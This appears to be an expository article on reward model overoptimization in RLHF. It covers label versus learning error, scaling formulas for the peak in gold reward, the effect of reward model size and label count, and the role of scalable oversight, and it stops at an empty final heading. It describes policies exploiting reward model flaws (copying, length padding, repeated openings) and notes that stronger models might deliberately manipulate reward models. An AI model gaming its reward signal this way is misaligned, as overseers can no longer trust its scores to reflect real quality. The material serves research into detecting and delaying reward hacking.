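# Whether Better Oversight Labels Delay Reward Model Overoptimization

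## Labels, reward models and the peak in true quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the comparisons, and the reward model's scores then steer the language model's training. The language model's answers improve for a while, then start to get worse even though the scores keep rising. Researchers call this later stage reward model overoptimization.

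Scalable oversight research aims to produce reliable judgments on tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge, and it might delay overoptimization. Whether this works depends on why the answers get worse. The judgments used to train the reward model may have been wrong, or the reward model may have learned sound judgments badly. Better oversight directly affects only the judgments.

### From labels to a trained policy

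The clearest worked example is still an early OpenAI experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one post, a 20-year-old with two jobs forgot to give one boss her hours at the other, so she isn't on this week's schedule, and she wants to know how to make amends. One model summarized this correctly, and labelers gave its summary 5 out of 7. Another model wrote that she was scheduled for "the wrong week", which is false, and labelers gave its summary 3.

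The language model being trained is called the policy. It has already been trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The rest of its training has three steps.

First, an overseer supplies labels. The overseer does the judging and can be a person, a model, or a procedure that combines them. Here it was a pool of hired labelers, who read a post and picked the better of two summaries. Each choice is one label. Labelers compare because, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch.

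Second, developers fit a reward model to the labels. The model takes in a post and a summary and returns a numerical score. Fitting adjusts the scores until the gap between two summaries' scores matches the odds that a labeler would choose one over the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to labelers choosing the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

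Third, the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. No person reads these summaries during training.

The third step, reinforcement learning, uses a reward model because human labels are too few and too expensive. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of labeler hours. A single reinforcement learning run then needed scores for a million summaries. At one minute each, people would have spent almost 17,000 hours scoring them, and the next run would have needed new scores. Human data is still expensive, and Lambert (2026) puts the cost of getting the most out of it at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

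Some newer training methods don't use a fitted reward model. Instead, a judge or verifier, such as another language model or a program that checks mathematical answers, scores each output directly. This removes one source of error but leaves others. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

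Reddit posts are an easy case for an overseer, since anyone can read the post and catch the mistake about the schedule. A long proof or a large change to a program is much harder to check. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to pursue tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and mentioned training models to help people judge quickly and accurately. This is the basic idea of scalable oversight. A person judges with the help of an assistant, or through some more elaborate arrangement, and the labels should stay reliable on tasks the person could not judge alone.

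### How far the policy has moved

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to track how far training has moved a policy from its starting point. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of each possible output's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

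Suppose the starting policy could write only two summaries of the post about the two jobs: a plain one, with probability 90%, and one that ends in a plea for help, with probability 10%. If training brings them to 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training reverses them, to 10% and 90%, it is 1.76 nats. The divergence is large when the policy often produces outputs that it used to produce rarely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of the KL divergence as its distance, d, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. In the example, d is 0.71 in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

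Two common ways to make a policy score higher are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, usually with a penalty on KL divergence to keep it near its starting point. Best-of-n draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n. In the Reddit experiments, this was 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512, while the final reinforcement learning policy, also with 1.3 billion parameters, ended up 18 nats from its start.

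These figures do not mean that reinforcement learning optimized more than three times as hard as best-of-512. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward model score, the two methods gave summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had reached a higher KL. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their own experiments and advise against using KL to compare methods. Saying that one peak is "further out" than another therefore makes sense only within one method.

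### The rise and the fall

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and the gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth. To find out how the two diverge, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually a higher score meant a worse summary. The most heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting policy, produced text such as "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of its summaries repeat the same few phrases and end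 in a misspelled plea for help, but they still carry the rough gist of the post.

The peak is the highest gold reward the policy reaches during training, and overoptimization is everything after it. Wang and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that high-scoring outputs are better early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. The scores for these outputs depend on surface features that happened to accompany quality in that data. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does well even on fresh examples when judged by the reward model's scores.

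### Label error and learning error

The proxy reward can differ from what people want because of label error, learning error, or both. Label error is the difference between the standard the labels reflect and what people want. Learning error is the difference between the reward model's scores and that standard.

The post about the two jobs illustrates the first problem, label error. A third candidate summary copies the post's opening lines, which give the ages of the writer and the boss and how long she has held each job. The summary is accurate but leaves out the problem the post describes, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave it 3 out of 7. A hurried labeler who checked only whether a summary's sentences appear in the post would pick the copied lines every time. A reward model could predict those choices with no learning error, and the policy would still learn to copy.

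Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained an earlier summarizer on 60,000 labels. On Reddit posts it copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, which is quick to check for. The training succeeded by the labelers' standard, but the researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers had judged. The labelers had some reason for their preference, since 26 of 30 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that had only imitated human summaries.

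Even if a careful reader does the labeling and always picks the summary that a good judge would pick, the reward model still has to generalize from a limited set of pairs. If the better summary in those pairs is usually the longer one, the reward model may learn to reward length itself and rank a padded summary of the two-jobs post above a crisp one, although no labeler ever did so. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this kind. They had labelers edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

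Label error can be random or systematic. In the Reddit training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if some of the disagreement came from random slips that cancel out. Majority voting does not remove a habit that the labelers share, such as favouring copied sentences.

Scalable oversight aims to reduce label error. How much this helps when a reward model generalizes badly even from good labels is a separate, harder question.

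### What counts as gold

Experiments use different sources of gold reward, and the source determines which errors they can detect. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters then learned from those labels. Because the labels always agree with the gold standard, any fall in gold reward is learning error. Gao and colleagues call the lack of any gap between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. Lambert describes a different setup, used by Bai and colleagues in 2022, which splits one set of human labels in half and fits a reward model to each half. The policy trains against one model, and the other serves as the check. This check misses any mistake that both models share, including every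 mistake in the labels.

Stiennon and colleagues asked people for fresh judgments, but these judges came from the same pool as the original labelers, so the fall in quality in their experiment is again evidence about learning error. Ziegler and colleagues call this practice "perilous" because a policy can score well by exploiting the quirks of the people who both train and grade it. Where a task has a checkable answer, researchers can use the correct answer as gold, which reveals label error too.

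A gold standard in one experiment may also be a poor proxy in another. In a controlled test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced human judgment with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and trained policies to continue stories in a cheerful tone. A policy trained with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. However, a policy trained on 5,000 human labels beat the policy trained on the classifier in 77% of comparisons.

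### Three meanings of "delay"

The claim that better labels delay overoptimization could mean that the peak in gold reward comes after more optimization, that it is higher, or that gold reward falls more gently after it. These can occur together. Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples, on ROUGE, an automatic score of the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a clearly lower level than with their reward models, then fell much faster.

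The KL divergence at which gold reward peaks does not determine how much a policy has gained by then. Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, against the same small reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, but the larger policy, which started out better, gained less by that point. The comparison varied the policy and kept the labels fixed, so it provides no evidence about the effect of oversight.

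Which meaning matters depends on what a developer can observe. A developer who can measure gold reward during training will stop at the peak, and cares mainly about its height. Usually the developer can see only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after gold reward peaks, and has to guess when to stop. A later peak makes overshooting less likely, and a gentler decline reduces the gold reward lost by overshooting.

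## The shape of the curve and the size of the reward model

A formula for the whole curve makes it easier to compare the location of the peak, its height and the steepness of the fall. In 2022 Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning, each with two constants, and measured how the constants change as the reward model grows. Because their labels always match the gold standard, the results concern only learning error and show how far the peak can move while the labels stay the same.

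### An experiment with error-free labels

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labelers because tracing a whole curve takes far more judgments than a research team can afford. The 6-billion-parameter gold model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, answered prompts from the same project, and the gold model labeled pairs of its answers.

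Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the 100,000 comparisons to test the reward models and trained the proxies on the other 90,000. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did hardly better than chance. The gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the size difference imitates real training, where people's preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

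The labels were constructed so that the better answer always won. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random, with the better answer winning only most of the time, but dropped this because it made the results noisier.

They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means the policy's answers have improved by one standard deviation.

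One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples to choose from, a small reward model with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well, at 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score dropped to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would call that a mistake by the gold model, but the experiment can't detect it because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good. Results for single prompts are also erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

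### Two formulas

For best-of-n, the gold reward R at distance d from the starting policy is

R = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β take different values for the two methods, and they depend on the reward model. In both formulas α measures how much gold reward the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β measures how quickly that gain wears off with distance.

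Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different ones on their data, so it matters whether the formulas also predict new data. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing complete runs.

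The reinforcement learning formula also has a known fault close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The first tiny step of training would therefore bring an unlimited gain relative to its size. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse, so they kept the original.

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gave a theoretical limit on how steep the early rise can be. It assumes that the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that a policy at distance d from its starting point can then gain at most √2·σ·d, whatever reward model or training method produced it. Best-of-n sampling shows where this bound comes from. The largest of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log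 n) above the average, and choosing it gives a KL divergence of a little under log n. The gain therefore grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues use units in which σ is 1, so on this assumption α in the best-of-n formula cannot exceed about 1.41. A perfect reward model would have α close to that ceiling and β close to zero. An imperfect one can have a lower α, a positive β, or both.

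The curve has the same shape when there is no separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), adjust the policy itself until it gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarizers on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, using three such methods, three model sizes and seven strengths of the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. The gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the ones in the dataset. With all three methods, it rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Many of the policies with the weakest penalty peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data.

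Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d, which is the best-of-n formula, did about equally well. There is therefore good evidence, extending beyond the original experiment, for a rise and fall that depends on d, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning needs its own formula with a logarithm.

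### Where the peak lies

The peak is the point where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d* = α/(2β). Putting this distance back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). (In the caption to a chart of predicted maximum scores, Gao and colleagues print α/(2β) as the height, but that expression is the location.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at d* = exp(α/β − 1). There, α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd*.

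| Method | Distance at the peak | Height of the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

In an invented example, best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, and has a height of 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing among about 150 samples. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.20 and leaves α unchanged, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and rises to 1.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples. The 20% cut in β raises the peak by a quarter and lets the developer usefully draw about nine times as many samples.

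A lower β also makes the fall gentler. The best-of-n formula is a parabola, so overshooting the peak by a distance x lowers gold reward by βx². If the developer in the example continues to 60,000 samples, gold reward drops from 1 to 0.66 with the old reward model and from 1.25 to 1.16 with the new one. This example shows all three kinds of delay.

Raising α from 1 to 1.25 while β stays at 0.25 again moves the peak to 6.25 nats, but its height is now 1.56. The gold reward lost by overshooting the peak by a given distance stays the same. An improvement in α is therefore more useful to a developer who can measure gold reward and stop in time, while an improvement in β also protects a developer who can't. This matters for oversight research because either improvement can move the peak out, so reporting only that shift doesn't show which one occurred.

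Reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats and has a height of 1.36. The same 20% cut, to β = 0.4, moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. A small error in estimating β would shift the predicted peak by a similar amount, so the formula is less reliable for predicting when to stop a reinforcement learning run than for predicting the general shape of the curve.

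### Larger reward models with the same labels

To measure the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 90,000 comparisons fixed and changed only the proxy's parameter count. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically for both methods. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

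At d = 1 the logarithm is zero and the formula gives R = α, so on the fitted curves every reward model brings the policy to the same gold reward at a distance of 1 nat. The curves separate only after that. A bigger reward model helped little early in training, but it let the policy be optimized further before gold reward declined. As β falls with α fixed, the peak also comes later and is higher, as long as it lies beyond d = 1.

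So the peak moved a long way without any change in the labels. A developer who hires more careful labelers and switches to a larger reward model in the same month cannot tell whether the labelers caused a later peak. Separating the two effects requires holding the reward model fixed, but reward models grow with every generation of language models. More comparisons also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean trend for data size.

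These proxies were small by current standards. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the design with larger, generative reward models, which read two responses and write a verdict, "A" or "B", where an ordinary reward model returns a number. The task was writing short stories. The 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned from votes on Reddit stories and matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. It relabeled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels. As before, these labels are correct by the gold standard, so the experiment measures learning error.

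They then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses and the reward model picks the winner of each. They measured quality in Elo, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, which the gold model judged. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, reward models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. The peak kept rising as the reward model grew to more than three times the size of the policy.

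These results support the 2022 finding about the height of the peak but are less informative about its location. The peaks came between steps 420 and 460 of runs about 460 steps long, so some of the policies may still have been improving. The pattern was also less regular for reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict, where the model with 8 billion parameters gave a slightly higher peak than the one with 14 billion.

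*RewardDance* (2025) reports the same trend in image and video generation, where scaling reward models from 1 to 26 billion parameters reduced reward hacking and improved output.

Rafailov and colleagues' results on direct alignment also fit this pattern, although in those methods the policy acts as its own reward model, so the sizes of the two cannot vary separately. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from its starting point under the same penalty and began to get worse almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was more resistant, and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, one of the three methods.

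### Why the scores fail away from the training data

Random error in the reward model's scores does not by itself explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in gold reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy reward, equal to the variance of the gold scores divided by the total variance. If the noise has half the variance of the gold scores, two thirds of the apparent gain is real, and expected gold reward keeps rising as proxy reward rises.

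If the expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, it rises whenever the proxy score does. Noise of this kind makes the scores overstate the policy's quality, but further optimization never lowers that quality. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α, since proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d and α is lower than the slope of that growth. The fall in gold reward must come from another cause, or from noise that breaks the assumptions, for instance by producing a few extremely wrong scores.

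Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, the failure described earlier, in which optimization pushes the policy toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant named it in 2018 after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better within the training data, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. They had seen policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

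On this reading, β measures how inaccurate the reward model's scores become outside its training distribution, and the smooth fall in β with size means that larger reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. This is an interpretation, since Gao and colleagues did not check the responses to see which features the policy had exploited, and the formula would fit equally well if something else caused the fall.

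Rafailov and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence for direct alignment. They measured how well length alone explained the variation in each model's learned preferences. Length explained much more of it in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the larger ones. Weaker models had relied on this simple feature and extrapolated from it further. Correcting for length during training did not remove the rise and fall, so length was not the only feature involved.

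They also give a small example of how sound training can leave the probabilities of unfamiliar responses undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and only two labels. One labeler preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The best fit gives these two answers equal probability, but the data contains no information about the third. A policy that splits evenly between the first two therefore fits as well as one that gives almost all its probability to the third and tiny equal shares to the others. To test whether training drifts this way, they built a toy problem with a single labeled pair of sequences. All three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probability of both labeled sequences fell.

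The gap in this example arises because the third answer has no label, and even a perfect overseer who judged the first two correctly would have left it unlabeled. Better labels on the same pairs would reduce this kind of failure only if they taught the reward model features that also hold for the unfamiliar answers.

Gao and colleagues could not study deliberate manipulation of the reward model as a cause of overoptimization because their policies were too weak to do it. They expect that the formulas may break down for models that can.

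### Larger policies

As noted earlier, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for Gao and colleagues' 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies. They had expected the larger policy to peak earlier, because a stronger policy should be better at finding a reward model's weak spots. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures more directly how far a policy exploits the reward model, was also nearly the same for both. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters instead of 12 million.

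They offer a possible explanation based on other researchers' finding that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to reweighting the initial policy's probabilities by reward. If training does this, a larger policy differs only in starting from a better imitation of the human demonstrations, and the flawed reward reweights it in the same way. But they tried only two policy sizes and say they could have missed a trend.

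Raychev and colleagues got a different result when they trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before giving its verdict. The 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion policies were still close to their best when the runs ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion policy peaked highest but earliest, around step 130, and then declined. With a reward model of the same size that gives its verdict without reasoning, larger policies simply did better.

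The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and had no reliable KL measurements for these runs. If a larger policy moved further in KL per step, it would peak after fewer steps but at the same KL. In Gao and colleagues' own runs, however, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps, so this explanation is only a possibility. Either way, a stopping point that was safe for one policy may be too late for a larger one trained against the same reward model.

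### Does equal accuracy mean equal robustness?

A developer cannot know β in advance, but can easily measure how well a reward model predicts held-out labels. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss (the average penalty for wrong or badly calibrated predictions on held-out pairs) are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how many labels they were trained on. A small model trained on many labels would then be as robust as a large model trained on fewer, if their validation losses were equal. To test this, they compared validation loss with the gold reward of best-of-1,000 for many combinations of model size and data size, and called the result weak evidence for the hypothesis.

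Later experiments suggest that relying on the hypothesis is unsafe. If it held, it would answer much of the question about oversight, because researchers could check whether better labels lower the validation loss and infer the effect on the peak without compute-heavy optimization runs.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, after randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. Proxy and gold disagree partly because of the flipped labels and partly because of learning error. Accuracy predicted policy quality, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of different quality,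 and they overoptimized to different degrees. The paper's slides suggest that effects other than simple noise may be responsible, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' reading of β.

Raychev and colleagues found a case where more accurate reward models trained worse policies. At every size, their reasoning reward models predicted the gold labels more accurately than their direct-answer models. But the direct-answer models trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, and their policies peaked 126 Elo points higher on average. Within the training of a single reasoning model, the checkpoint from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than the checkpoint from step 300, with 82.3%.

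The two kinds of reward model also differed in their training method, so reasoning may not explain this result. The gold model also answers directly, so it may miss the same flaws as the direct reward models. When a different and much larger model compared the best stories from both sides, it preferred those from the side trained with direct reward models in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct side opened with the same line, and the gold model still rated them highly. Even so, accuracy on held-out pairs did not predict success by the gold standard the labels came from.

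Neither experiment refutes the hypothesis as Gao and colleagues stated it, because accuracy measures only how often a reward model picks the right response, while validation loss also depends on how confident the model is. For direct alignment, Rafailov and colleagues checked both accuracy and loss. Within each model size, accuracy had no visible relation to summary quality, and loss was not a strong predictor of it either.

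The choice of test pairs may be part of the problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems. Their gold reward was whether the final answer was correct, which exposes label error as well as learning error. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold and proxy scores of each reward model. They defined the degree of overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. The name is slightly misleading, because the area would also be large for a reward model whose scores rose faster than the gold reward, even if the gold reward never fell. Still, the measure predicted how well the reward models performed both in best-of-64 and in reinforcement learning,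 where it accounted for more than 70% of the variation.

Measuring overoptimization took more than 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 versions of a test that needed fewer calls, looking for one that would give the same ranking. The worst version compared correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF. Accuracy on these pairs explained about 3% of the variation in overoptimization for one policy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for step-by-step solutions written by a model, and a reward model can score well on such pairs by looking at length. The best version, which explained 94% of the variation, compared three correct and three incorrect solutions from a random mix of models and counted a success only if the reward model scored all the correct ones above all the incorrect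 ones.

This fits the account of failure outside the training distribution. The same shortcuts work on held-out pairs drawn like the training pairs, so a reward model that depends on them looks as good as one that doesn't. Varied responses without an obvious difference in length or style are closer to what an optimized policy will produce. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating their measure as a target in itself, since the tests that tracked it most closely were not the best predictors of reinforcement learning results. One test that matched it almost perfectly explained 74% of the variation in those results, while another explained 83%.

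## More labels and fewer random errors

A developer who cannot use a larger reward model can still improve its training data by buying more labels or more careful ones. Quantity and care can partly substitute for each other, because random mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate. Random mistakes are also the easiest label errors to study, since researchers can take labels that match a gold standard exactly and flip some of them.

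### How many labels a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment with different numbers of comparisons. The gold model still supplied every label, so the differences between runs come from learning error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing against them raised the gold reward little. Past that point, more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

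The threshold could have reflected too few training steps, since a reward model trained on few comparisons also gets few updates. To check, the researchers trained reward models for one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many updates as the four passes. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over the 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 with the 8,000 comparisons, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Extra passes left the gold reward after optimization unchanged, while extra comparisons raised it substantially. The small datasets had too little information, and more training on the same pairs could not make up for that.

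Larger reward models did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. Gao and colleagues suspected this might be peculiar to their setup, because it disagreed with other findings inside OpenAI. The sweep shows that more labels help, but it gives no rule for how much because it produced no clean trend in α and β.

The same pattern appears outside language. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, trained a small model that simulates traffic scenes with up to 128 road users. A program produced the preferences by ranking simulated scenes by how closely they matched what real road users had done in the same situation. The method updates the model directly from these rankings, without a reward model. The gold reward was a separate realism score. With an average of half a ranking per training scene, training moved the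 model away from its starting point and made it less realistic. More rankings gave a more realistic model at the same KL divergence, though moving too far still made the simulations worse. Some of that decline may be label error, because the similarity measure used for the rankings differs from the realism score.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing rule in September 2026. The first part of their result is the limit described earlier, that a policy at distance d can gain at most √2·σ·d. The second part limits how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, however far it moves.

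Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The training data consists of M comparisons between pairs from the pool, and whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. The starting policy chooses a relevant response without any knowledge of rewards. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed a budget K, which is d² in the earlier notation. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

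σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has one part for the KL budget K and one for the labels. The budget part uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence between the new and old distributions plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under the old one. Here f is t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to the rewards, so its chosen reward behaves like a single normal draw, and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound holds for every t and is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

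The number of labels limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward and no gain. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than choose the best relevant one. On average, at most 2pM compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the highest of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Choosing the best t as before gives the exact limit, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 accounts for the option of choosing a response outside the comparisons and gaining nothing. The policy is subject to both limits, so the smaller one applies.

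The table shows the limit for an invented value of p, 0.01.

| Comparisons | KL budget beyond which the ceiling stops rising | Ceiling on the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 4,800 | 4.6 nats | 3.0σ |
| 38,400 | 6.6 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the labels by 500 but less than doubles the ceiling, from about 2.3σ to 4.2σ. The useful budget grows by about 6 nats. Each further doubling of the labels adds about 0.7 nats to the useful budget, but raises the ceiling by less than the one before. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the ceiling by 0.16σ.

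The fraction p measures how far a comparison made for one prompt helps with others. The limit depends on p and M only through their product pM, so a reward model that generalizes ten times as widely would have the same effect on the limit as ten times as many labels.

Aouad and colleagues describe a way to come close to the ceiling: take √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. A policy that then chooses the best-ranked relevant response, as far as its KL budget allows, gains at least the ceiling divided by about √2 once the budget and the dataset are large. For p = 0.01, the guarantee starts only at 80,000 comparisons. They recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

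A shortage of labels alone does not create that risk. The lower limit in the proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels (the posterior mean). With such a proxy, any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. Gold reward rises until the policy has used all the information in the labels, then stays level. In this model, having fewer labels means that gold reward levels off closer to that of the starting policy. For gold reward to fall, the reward model has to give some responses higher scores than the labels justify.

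### Testing the law

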